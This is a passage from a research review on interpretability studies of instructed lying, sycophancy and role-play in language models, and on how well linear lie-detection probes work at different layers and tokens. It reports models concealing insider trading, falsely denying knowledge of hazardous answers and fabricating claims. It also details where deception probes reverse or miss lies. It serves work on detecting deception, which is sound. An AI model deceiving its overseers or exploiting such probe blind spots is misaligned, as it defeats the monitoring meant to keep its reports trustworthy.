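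Campbell and colleagues got the idea of looking for such a turning point from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). That study gave models classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or topic, with worked examples that all had wrong labels. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an earlier layer's activations to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Predictions were about equally accurate after correct and incorrect examples until a "critical layer", and then the accuracies diverged. This happened at layers 13 to 14 in GPT-J and layers 13 to 17 in LLaMA-2-7B.

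Removing everything after layer 16 of GPT-J raised its average accuracy on prompts with incorrect examples from 37.4% to 47.7%. Removing only the attention heads in those layers worked almost as well, while removing only the MLPs had little effect. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to late heads that copy the wrong labels from the examples. Removing five of these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones.

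### A truth direction that turns with depth

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, followed the reversal layer by layer in three newer models trained to follow instructions (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B). They wrote 156 versions of the instruction to lie so that the result would not depend on one wording. At each layer, they computed the difference in means between true and false statements, once from honest runs and once from lying runs. The cosine similarity *c* between these two directions is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

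Their rotation metric is the largest drop in this similarity from any layer *i* in the first half of the model to any layer *j* in the second half:

r = max (c_i − c_j)

For example, if the cosine is 0.9 at layer 8 and −0.7 at layer 28, r is at least 1.6. According to Yang and colleagues, r ranges from 0 (no rotation) to 2 (rotation from parallel to opposite).

In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are roughly parallel when true and false statements first separate. From about layer 9 of 32, the angle between them grows until they are perpendicular and, in the later layers, nearly opposite. "Rotation" here refers to this growing angle, since both directions can change from layer to layer.

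The researchers ran the same analysis on three other tasks. For sycophancy, the system prompt told the model to agree with the user, who then stated a wrong opinion. For spatial perspective, Alice and Bob sat facing each other, and the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from Bob's point of view instead of Alice's. As a control, they compared questions the model reliably got right with questions it reliably got wrong without being told to. They call these uninstructed errors hallucination.

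| Task | Wordings | Average r | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

If the two directions start out exactly parallel, an average r of 1.447 means their cosine falls to about −0.45, an angle of 117 degrees. "Nearly opposite" therefore describes the clearest cases better than it describes the average wording.

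r is the largest drop among many pairs of layers, so it can be large by chance. The p-values come from shuffling the true/false labels 10,000 times and recomputing r. Shuffled labels gave an r at least as large as the sycophancy result 63% of the time, so that result is not evidence of rotation, although the main text presents sycophancy as following the same pattern as lying. The hallucination control passes the test, so the case for treating hallucination differently rests on its geometry. True and false statements separate less well, and their activations form curves rather than a line.

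Rotation was weaker when the model failed to lie, with an average r of 1.03 compared with 1.45 for successful lies, though the 1.03 average comes from only six wordings. Rotation was also noisier in OLMo, which was less reliable at following the instruction to lie.

Similar patterns appeared when no prompt told the model to lie. In one scenario, the model played a Volkswagen salesman and told a customer who asked about the rigged emissions test that the cheating was an accident. Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed lies by how the activations in a single run changed across layers. It was 90% accurate on explicit instructions, compared with 33% for guessing, and 77% accurate on wordings it had not seen. When trained on explicit instructions and tested on goal-driven lies like the salesman's, it was 68% accurate.

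### Truth or the planned answer

The reversal could occur even if the model's representation of truth stays the same. A true statement leads to the answer "True" in an honest run and "False" in a successful lie, so if late layers mainly represent the answer the model is about to give, a direction computed from truth labels will reverse. Campbell and colleagues note that the representation that flips could be of truth, of intent or of the answer tokens.

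The earlier formula for truth and association shows how this could work if the planned answer takes the place of association. The activation at the last token is then

h = t · τ + y · α

where t and τ still stand for truth, y is +1 if the planned answer is "True" and −1 if it is "False", and α is now the direction for the planned answer, perpendicular to τ. The difference in means is 2(τ + α) in honest runs, where y = t, and 2(τ − α) in lying runs, where y = −t. The cosine between the two is

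c = (|τ|² − |α|²) / (|τ|² + |α|²)

In early layers, before the model has planned an answer, α is close to zero and c is close to 1. When α is as long as τ, c is 0, and when α is three times as long, c is −0.8. The measured directions would therefore go from nearly parallel to nearly opposite even though τ stays the same. A cosine of −0.45 in late layers would require α to be only about 1.6 times as long as τ. Negation can reverse a probe in the same way.

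The spatial task also fits this explanation, because the correct answer from Bob's side is the opposite of the one from Alice's. Hallucinations are harder to explain, because they are also wrong answers and their directions in late layers should be reversed, but Yang and colleagues saw no consistent change from parallel to opposite. The formula might still apply if the model had no usable representation of truth for these questions, since the directions would then not be parallel at the start.

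### Heads that carry the instruction

To look for causes, Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual heads in honest runs with their average outputs in lying runs. Most heads had almost no effect on the answer, and the few with a large effect were mostly in layers 13 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. As they replaced more of these top heads together, up to 30, the answer and the rotation both shifted towards those of a lying run. Replacing random heads had little effect on either.

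The experiment does not directly establish that rotation affects behaviour, because it never changes the rotation while holding everything else constant. The paper's results section acknowledges that the experiment does not establish this and says it instead suggests a common cause of both, which is the better reading. The introduction, however, describes the result as evidence of a causal link between rotation and behaviour.

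An average over many statements can carry the instruction to lie, but not whether a particular statement is true, so these heads probably bring in the instruction, which other parts of the model then combine with the statement. The heads can't explain the start of the rotation around layer 9, because they are in later layers and a head can only affect activations from its own layer onwards.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a large shift at a similar depth in the same Llama model. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector into a small number of features from a large set. Average features under truthful and neutral prompts were almost the same as each other throughout the model, with cosine similarities above 0.95. Average features under a deceptive prompt diverged from these most in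 layers 10 to 16.

This shift shows where the instruction changes the activations, but not whether it changes how the model represents truth. The deceptive prompt contains words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly", which would change the average features regardless of the statement. Long and colleagues also trained separate probes for each prompt at every layer, using the instructed answer as the label. A new probe can learn a reversed direction as easily as the original one, so its accuracy can't show whether the direction reversed. The researchers interpret the probes' success under all three prompts as a sign that the model's factual signal survives, but the probes could do equally well if the activations held only the planned answer.

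### Preparing a lie over template tokens

Chat models read a few template tokens between the user's message and their own reply. These tokens mark the end of one turn and the start of the next, and are the same in every conversation. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) argue that Llama-3.1-8B uses them as a scratchpad for lies.

The logit lens gave the first hint. The researchers told the model to lie about the capital of Australia. At the question mark, the late layers favoured "Canberra", the correct answer. At one of the template tokens, they favoured wrong cities such as "Sydney", "Perth" and "New York", and the model then answered "Melbourne". The model also rehearsed its answer in a similar way in truthful runs, so rehearsal alone isn't specific to lying.

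The team then blocked attention between chosen tokens, or set the outputs of components to zero, and rated how good the resulting lies were. Averaged over 200 examples, the results suggest this sequence:

1. Around layer 10, the template tokens draw on the subject of the question ("Australia").
2. Around layers 11 to 12, they draw on the words that tell the model to lie.
3. Around layer 13, the last token picks up the combined information and the model starts to produce the lie.

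Most of these interventions covered five layers at a time, so the layer numbers are approximate. In Qwen2.5-7B, a similar process took place later, in layers 13 to 23 of 28.

When Huan and colleagues zeroed the MLP outputs over the template tokens in early and middle layers (roughly 1 to 15), a model told to lie often told the truth instead. Zeroing them had much less effect when the model was answering truthfully, and zeroing the attention outputs at the same tokens and layers also had little effect. The researchers conclude that the model's use of these tokens as a scratchpad is specific to lying.

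That conclusion goes too far, because the experiments compare lying only with ordinary truthful answers and so can't separate lying from following an unusual instruction. The model answers truthfully by default, and this behavior may survive damage that would disrupt a more complicated task. Following an instruction to answer in French, or to name the second-largest city, might depend on the template tokens just as much as lying does.

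Zeroing also puts the model in an unnatural state, which casts doubt on these results as it does on the punctuation experiments. Among the MLPs, zeroing those around layer 2 had the largest effect, but in the attention results, the template tokens don't receive the instruction to lie until layers 11 to 12. The MLPs around layer 2 are therefore unlikely to be computing the lie. Zeroing them may instead disrupt whatever later layers need to process the instruction.

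Copying in activations from an honest run avoids most of this problem, since those activations occur naturally. The patching results in LLaMA-2-70B give some evidence of this kind. Patching only the last token hardly helped, and much of the effect came from tokens near the start of the reply. But that patch also covered other tokens, so it doesn't isolate the template's effect.

Huan and colleagues also found that only a few heads in layers 13 and 15 mattered much for lying, close to where Yang and colleagues found theirs in the same model. At each step, they added the head whose removal reduced lying the most. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads cut lying to the rate at which the model gets the same questions wrong by accident. When told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, the model called him a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads zeroed it described him as the founder of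 Amazon. As with the template tokens, the heads could carry the instruction to lie or instructions more generally.

### When the pressure comes from a user's opinion

Sycophantic models give false answers without being explicitly told to lie. In *Representations in Motion*, the model was told to agree with the user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead used multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly until the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

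They copied the last token's activations from a run without the opinion into a run with it, one layer at a time. This began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. For comparison, they made a version with no opinion and two answer letters swapped, so that the correct letter changed from D to B, for example. Copying activations into this version had almost no effect until layer 17.

Information about the user's opinion reaches the last token from about layer 12, and the model selects an answer letter from layer 17 onwards. The comparison separates these two steps, which a true/false experiment tends to mix up. Early heads that carry the opinion had little effect in the version with swapped letters. Removing a small set of them eliminated most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were also in the top ten for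 open-ended trivia questions, so they don't just track answer letters.

Yang and colleagues propose that a model first retrieves the truth and then transforms it. In Chen and colleagues' somewhat different account, the user's opinion comes first and biases which answer the model retrieves, so the last token need not hold the correct answer beforehand. The tasks also differ, since a multiple-choice question lists the candidate answers, while a true/false statement has to be checked. When the user asked only "Are you sure?" without proposing an alternative, a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer.

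Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for attention heads that sycophancy shares with other tasks. Pandey ranked heads by how much their output at the last token differed between two conditions, such as true and false statements. Across twelve models, 40% to 87% of the top heads for judging statements were also top heads for sycophancy. In seven models, instructed lying and sycophancy shared 25% to 74% of their top heads, a lower range but still far more than the one shared head expected by chance.

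In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the heads shared by sycophancy and factual judgement raised the rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads carry a signal that something is wrong, which the model needs to disagree with a user. Removing the heads that Chen and colleagues targeted reduced sycophancy instead, so some heads seem to bring in the user's opinion and others to counteract it. Because accuracy barely changed, the model must be able to judge isolated statements without the shared heads, even though the outputs of those heads differ strongly between true and false statements.

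### Reversals during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied a reversal that develops over several exchanges. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions and recorded its activations over the answer, once with "Yes" inserted and once with "No". This let them compare a true and a false answer to the same question, regardless of which one the model would have chosen.

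The researchers first trained a probe on questions without prior conversation. When a user then said it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe scored false answers above true ones. The probe may have learned to detect the appropriate answer instead of the true one, since the two are normally the same. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by whether each answer was factually true, to obtain a direction that still scored true answers higher under that prompt.

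Even this direction reversed in other conversations. In one, the model had apparently spent several turns describing the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. The probe then ranked false answers about chakras above true ones, while its scores for general science questions changed little. The model's own accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions but was still 95% on general questions. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect, although the "true" answers to such questions are more debatable.

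The researchers replayed these conversations from existing text as if Gemma had written them, and a conversation that Gemma did take part in produced similar results. When two copies of a model argued about consciousness, the direction reversed with each change of speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, which would explain these quick changes better than a lasting change in what it represents as true.

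Depth matters less here than in instructed lying. The reversal appeared in the first layers where the probe could reliably detect factuality, around layers 24 to 26, and remained in later layers. The difference could be because a long conversation affects the model differently than a short instruction does, or because the activations come from the answer instead of the token before it. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

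### What a probe trained on honest text reports

A probe trained only on honest text keeps the direction θ that separated true from false there. Let θ′ be the difference in means when the model is lying, at the same layer and token. For a difference-in-means probe, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements is then

θ · θ′ = |θ| |θ′| c

so it has the same sign as the cosine. Suppose the model answers "True" to "The city of Chicago is in Canada." because of an instruction to lie:

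| Read position | Cosine | Score of the false statement | Compared with the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer where truth is readable | Near 1 | Low, as in honest text | They disagree, which reveals the lie |
| Layer in the middle of the change | Near 0 | Uninformative | No reliable comparison |
| Late layer | Near −1 | High, like a true statement in honest text | They agree, which hides the lie |

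The late probe may be just as accurate as the early one on honest text, so testing it there wouldn't reveal the problem. An instruction to lie can also shift activations along θ whether or not the statement is true, which makes a fixed cutoff unreliable.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the reversal in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so we can't tell which of the two a probe trained only on those cases has learned. With rivals, the two are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the true bit is *a*, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is exactly 1 − *a*.

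In a Gemma-2-9B model that learned the game through rewards and always deceived rivals, probes trained on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth at the last layer. In the run plotted layer by layer, a probe trained this way reached 1.000 at earlier layers. When probes were also trained on rival cases, labelled with the true bit, the AUROC was 1.000 from layer 4 to the last layer.

The second result shows that the late layers hold more than the planned answer. To recover the true bit, a probe must keep the prescribed answer for allies and reverse it for rivals. No weighted sum of "the answer is 1" and "the listener is a rival" can do that, so the activations must contain other information about the truth. In the formula for truth and the planned answer, τ is still present, although α dominates. The true bit may be easier to recover in the game than in ordinary lying, because the prompt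 states it and the model may simply keep a copy. The probe trained on both kinds of case also had about twice as many examples.

A model can give false answers without reversing a probe's ranking. Two other models, one based on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Mistral-7B, learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. They were wrong about half the time, but probes trained on ally cases still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival cases. Because the models' answers to rivals did not depend on the truth, a late direction for the planned answer would not consistently rank the statements backwards.

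Probes at a middle layer of a large model failed without clearly reversing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, at a depth of 0.41. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. They did about as badly on statements that followed a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. In the second test, true statements counted as the lies because they went against the request, so a probe that tracked truth perfectly would have scored close to 0. A score near 0.55 means the probes tracked neither truth nor compliance with the request. Probes trained on all the domains together again did well on each.

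Retraining a probe can also create an apparent reversal. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals and, for each instruction, compared two probes on the same rival cases. One was trained on ally cases under that instruction, and the other on ally cases under a fixed reference instruction. Both classified new ally cases perfectly, but for one wording, their AUROCs on rival cases were 0.080 and 0.986. The model and its activations were identical, so the difference came entirely from the probes. A researcher who retrains a probe for every prompt could easily mistake such a difference for a change in how the model represents truth.

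## How lie detectors depend on the layer and tokens they read

When a model follows an instruction to lie, a truth probe that works in an early layer can give reversed results in a late one. Anyone who builds a lie detector has to choose which layer to read, and which tokens in a reply that may contain hundreds. It is hard to tell how much these choices matter by comparing published detectors, because they usually differ in layer, tokens and training data at once. A few recent studies vary only one of the three.

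### Liars' Bench and its probes

Several of these studies use Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies, all written by the four open models being tested and divided into seven datasets. In five, ordinary models convince a user of something false about themselves, choose a wrong answer to a hazardous question, deny knowing the answer to such a question, conceal insider trading, or lie because the prompt encourages it. The other two use models fine-tuned to lie, for example by denying that they know the user's gender.

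The benchmark's two main probes are linear and read different tokens:

- The Mean Probe averages the activations over the whole reply. Its training data consists of pairs in which the same statement follows either an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive.
- The Follow-Up Probe adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?" after the reply, inserts "No" as the model's answer, and reads the activations over that "No". If the reply was a lie, the "No" is a lie too.

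An alarm goes off when the score passes a cutoff that 1% of replies to ordinary instructions exceed.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark uses activations from layer 20 of 80. Both probes usually rate false denials of knowledge as more honest than the honest replies, with AUROCs of 0.12 and 0.14. A third probe, trained on examples of these lies, reaches 0.97 at the same layer. The layer 20 activations therefore differ between the lies and the honest replies, but not in the direction that the first two probes learn.

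### The same recipe at layers 20 and 40

Al Zami and colleagues trained probes by the Mean Probe's recipe at two layers. On denials of knowledge, the AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, the middle of the model. The table compares the benchmark's published results for layer 20 with theirs for layer 40:

| Kind of lie | Lies | Honest replies | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
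| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 167 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 134 | 2,000 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denying knowledge of the answer | 139 | 2,000 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Concealing insider trading | 423 | 657 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Lying when the prompt encourages it | 3,045 | 2,387 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Average | | | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Moving the probe up 20 layers corrects one reversal but creates another on insider trading. Reading an early layer to avoid the rotation seen when models are told to lie would be a bad rule for this benchmark, because the denials reverse at early layers.

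The probe's average AUROC is higher at layer 40 than at layer 20, but at the benchmark's cutoff it catches an average of only 28% of the lies at layer 40, compared with 49% at layer 20. On denials of knowledge, the layer 40 probe ranks responses very well but flags none of the 139 lies.

### How a good ranking can go with no detections

AUROC compares lies with honest replies from the same dataset, but the detector's cutoff comes from other text. Suppose the cutoff is 3.0 because 1% of replies to ordinary instructions score above it. In the dataset of denials, suppose three lies score 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and three honest replies score −2.0, −1.5 and −1.0. Every lie scores higher than every honest reply, so the AUROC is 1. But no lie reaches 3.0, so the detector flags none of them. A feature shared by all the replies in this dataset, such as their format, could lower their scores in this way.

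A cutoff of 0 would catch all three lies in the example, but lies are harder to catch in real data. Al Zami and colleagues also set a separate cutoff for each dataset, at a score that 1% of its honest replies exceeded. With these cutoffs, the layer-40 probe caught 32% of the lies on average, instead of 28%. Allowing false alarms on 10% of honest replies raised this to 66%.

The share of lies caught is still low because AUROC averages over all cutoffs, while a strict alarm flags only the highest scores. A few honest replies with very high scores barely affect the AUROC, but they can force the cutoff above the scores of most lies. Many of the honest replies among the denials of knowledge could have this effect.

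### The wording of a denial

Nearly all the lies in that dataset are denials, such as "I do not know the answer." So are a few of the honest replies, because the model sometimes really doesn't know. A rule that looks only at whether the reply denies knowledge would flag 125 of the 139 lies (89.9%) and 135 of the 2,000 honest replies (6.75%). For a rule with only two possible scores,

AUROC = (1 + share of lies flagged − share of honest replies flagged) / 2

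which gives 0.916 without any activations. The probe's 0.936 is hardly better. Even random directions do well here, because the difference in wording affects the activations so broadly. Of 1,000 random directions at layer 40, the best 2.5% had AUROCs above 0.926.

The wording rule also shows that a detector with a high AUROC can miss most lies at a strict cutoff. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it can flag only 20 honest replies, but 135 honest replies are denials with the same score as the lies. If it flagged denials at random until it reached 20 false alarms, it would catch only about 13% of the lies.

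One detector in the study flagged 88% of the lies at layer 40, using the benchmark's cutoff. It was the difference between the model's average activations when playing characters who deny what they know and its average activations when playing honest characters. But it also flagged 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge, so it evidently detected denials rather than lies.

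To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues used the 190 replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these, the layer-40 probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, still above the range for random directions, which reached 0.733. On all denials, whose wording varies a little, the probe scored 0.593, well within the random range.

The team also built a direction that can't rely on the wording of the reply. They wrote 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, inserted the same denials after both, and took the difference in means. On the 190 identical replies, this knowledge direction scored near chance at layer 20 (0.531). Its score rose to 0.722 at layer 28 and 0.783 at layer 32, then stayed close to 0.79 for most of the remaining layers.

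This is better evidence about depth than the jump from 0.109 to 0.936, because the reply is the same in every case. But it doesn't prove that the direction tracks knowledge, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and the direction could partly reflect the questions' topics.

### Which tokens of the reply to read

For the comparison of tokens, Al Zami and colleagues used another direction based on role-play. They took the average activations for 12 deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and subtracted those for 13 honest ones, such as a fact checker. This persona direction needs no labelled lies. They then kept the direction fixed within each layer and changed only the tokens it was applied to. The results are averages over the five datasets, and "caught" means the share of lies above the benchmark's cutoff:

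| Tokens read | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 | AUROC, layer 44 | Caught, layer 20 | Caught, layer 40 | Caught, layer 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token before the reply | 0.739 | 0.825 | 0.822 | 42% | 38% | 33% |
| First reply token | 0.753 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 33% | 23% | 14% |
| Last reply token | 0.843 | 0.880 | 0.882 | 31% | 42% | 35% |
| Average over the reply | 0.887 | 0.899 | 0.884 | 19% | 41% | 35% |
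| Highest-scoring 10% of tokens | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.907 | 35% | 53% | 47% |
| Highest-scoring token | 0.858 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 34% | 55% | 42% |

Averaging over tokens makes the AUROC nearly independent of the layer. With only the first reply token, the AUROC depends much more on the layer, rising by 0.11 between layers 20 and 40. At layer 40, the AUROC is about the same whether the detector uses the last token, the average or the highest-scoring token. However, the detector catches 55% of the lies with the highest-scoring token and only 41% with the average, which can dilute a brief signal.

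A detector reading the token before the reply reached an AUROC of 0.825, which can only come from the prompt. Some prompts make a lie much more likely than others, and a detector can score well by recognising them. At layer 20, the detector had its lowest AUROC at this token position but caught the most lies there, so the ranking of the six positions depends on whether one measures AUROC or the number of lies caught.

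Detectors did worse when they read the follow-up "No" than when they read the reply. At layer 20, the persona direction's average AUROC fell from 0.887 over the reply to 0.552 over the "No", and on insider trading it fell from 0.990 to 0.173. The AUROC of a probe trained on instruction pairs fell by about 0.10. In a related test that asked "Did you actually know the answer?", the sign of every direction depended on which answer the researchers had inserted. The inserted word may influence these activations more than the lie before it does.

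Lie detectors can also work better when the transcript includes the model's written reasoning. In Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition with fine-tuned and prompted liars, the persona direction had an average AUROC of 0.705 without the reasoning and 0.799 with it.

### Other models, and layers chosen afterwards

Moving the probe from an early layer to the middle layer improved lie detection on three of the benchmark's four models. The table gives the average AUROC of the published Mean Probe and of a probe trained the same way at the middle layer. Each model was tested on its own set of three to five datasets, so scores can't be compared across rows.

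| Model | Layers | Early layer | Middle layer | Lies caught at the middle layer with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 0.682 | 0.778 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 0.530 | 0.498 | 2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 40 | 0.570 | 0.766 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 0.527 | 0.783 | 28% |

The control for wording also gave mixed results. On identically worded denials, the knowledge direction scored 0.840 on Mistral, clearly above the 0.755 that random directions reached. It barely beat random directions on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584) and did not beat them on Gemma (0.585 against 0.622), but the Gemma test had only 34 lies.

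A small change of layer can have a large effect on performance. Al Zami and colleagues also measured how well the persona direction transfers by fitting its sign on one dataset and testing it on the others. On Gemma, the average AUROC was 0.425 at layer 28, 0.921 at layer 31 and 0.832 at layer 34. The measure exaggerates the jump somewhat, because if the direction is reversed on the fitting dataset, its sign is flipped for all the others. Even so, a researcher who used only layer 28 would have concluded that the method doesn't work on Gemma.

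On Qwen, the direction performed near chance until 71% of the way through the model, then reached 0.852 at one layer. The team found that layer only by looking at the test results, and they rightly don't count it as a success. Picking the best of 16 layers inflates the score, as it did in Vicidomini's test with swapped labels. It also requires labelled examples of the lies the detector is supposed to catch, which a deployed detector wouldn't have.

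The earlier table of five kinds of lie shows how large this effect can be. Choosing the better of layers 20 and 40 for each kind gives an average of 0.90, while neither layer alone averages above 0.78. Reporting only the better result for each dataset would describe a detector that nobody could build without knowing in advance which kind of lie it would be used on.

### Separating the layer from the training data

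Al Zami and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on lies that the models had told themselves, with labels based on the models' beliefs. Together with the earlier probes, this makes it possible to vary the layer and the training data independently:

| Training data | Llama, layer 20 | Llama, layer 40 | Gemma, layer 8 | Gemma, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or to deceive | 0.697 | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.783 |
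| The model's own lies and honest replies | 0.782 | 0.878 | 0.802 | 0.858 |

In Llama, either change improves the probe by 0.08 to 0.10, and the gains add up when both are made. In Gemma, moving to the middle layer improves the first probe by 0.27 but the second by only 0.06, so better training data largely makes up for a poor layer. The second dataset is also larger, at least for Llama (3,285 examples compared with 550), which may explain part of the gain from using it.

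Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared probes at two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B using the same training data. The training mixture included 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. For the test, they averaged the activations over each reply. To estimate a ceiling, they trained separate probes on half of each test dataset and tested them on the other half, using activations from the follow-up "No".

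| Kind of lie | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Ceiling at 20% | Ceiling at 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of the answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The figures don't support their conclusion that lies about hazardous questions are easier to separate in the earlier layer. Flipping the predictions at the later layer raises its AUROC from 0.31 to 0.69, which is better than the earlier layer's 0.64. The ceilings are nearly the same, and slightly higher at the later layer, so the activations at both layers contain a usable signal that the detector doesn't learn from the training data. Depth mainly changes whether the learned direction points the right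 way. For denials of the answer, part of the signal is presumably the wording again.

The best training data also depended on the layer. For wrong answers to hazardous questions, probes trained on fabrications did best at 20% depth and probes trained on omissions at 66%. Training on all three kinds of lie together was never best. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so small differences may be noise.

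A much larger comparison makes placement look almost irrelevant. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC came from each choice:

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive prompts used in training | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts used in training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
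| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The tiny share for tokens is striking because the token choices ranged from the first five reply tokens to the template tokens alone. The share for layers is less informative because it depends on which layers the team tried. On Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, all from the middle or later, so the share doesn't reflect how badly the early layers perform.

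The choice of lies in the validation data matters as well. The validation data for these 2,000 probes came from three datasets. Two of them, which cover convincing the user of a falsehood and lying when the prompt encourages it, are also in Liars' Bench. On those two, moving from layer 20 to layer 40 in Llama changed the AUROC by no more than about 0.03. The same move changed the AUROC by 0.6 on insider trading and 0.8 on denials of knowledge, neither of which was in the validation data.

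Natarajan and colleagues then fixed the layer and tokens and looked for better prompts. The prompt pair that did best on validation data raised the average AUROC on ten test datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset after seeing the test results raised it to 0.797. Some of that larger gain may be real, since different lies may need different probes, but some comes from choosing the pair after the fact, as it does with layers.

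### What other probes read

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They showed the model true statements, each after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and trained the probe on every token of each statement except the last five. Natarajan and colleagues explain that this cuts off the text before the fact is complete, for instance at "The blue whale is the", so the probe has to learn the intention that the instruction creates. The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included insider trading.

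That result may depend on the layer. When von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the probe by the original selection method, they chose layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B. The similar Mean Probe also does well on insider trading at nearby layer 20, but a Mean Probe built the same way at the much later layer 40 rates those lies as less deceptive than honest responses.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six Qwen and DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write arguments for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions. Their probes read only the final token, because averaging over tokens gave worse results. Probe accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the layers, and then declined slightly. The best probe was more than 90% accurate, while probes on the smallest models performed at chance.

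Moustafa and colleagues chose their 66% depth because of this finding, but it was the better depth for only some of their datasets. The preference for the final token doesn't hold either, since on Llama-3.3-70B the persona direction had a slightly higher AUROC when averaged over the reply than at the final token.

von Klinski and colleagues re-tested eight earlier probes on false replies that Llama gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. Each probe kept its original rule for choosing tokens. In one test, the false replies followed the character's prompt and the true ones followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the other, both kinds of reply followed the character's prompt. The table shows five of the earlier probes and a new one:

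| Training data | Tokens read | Layer | AUROC, different prompts | AUROC, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | All but the last five | 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Nearly the same, with a direction from principal component analysis | All but the last five | 34 | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Honest and deceptive replies followed by "Did you lie?" | The follow-up answer | 31 | 0.901 | 0.328 |
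| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | Last answer token | 34 | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True and false statements in a chat | End-of-turn token | 20 | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| The new probe: as above, plus true answers that break an instruction | End-of-turn token | 20 | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The last two probes read the same token at the same layer, so the gain of 0.08 to 0.09 comes from the training data. The effect is far larger when the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it, with AUROC rising from 0.105 to 1.000. The new probe had seen similar conflicts in training, so a good result was expected, but changing the layer could not have supplied those training examples.

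The first two probes read the same tokens and have almost the same training data, but they differ in both the layer they read and how their direction was fitted, so it isn't possible to tell what made their results differ.

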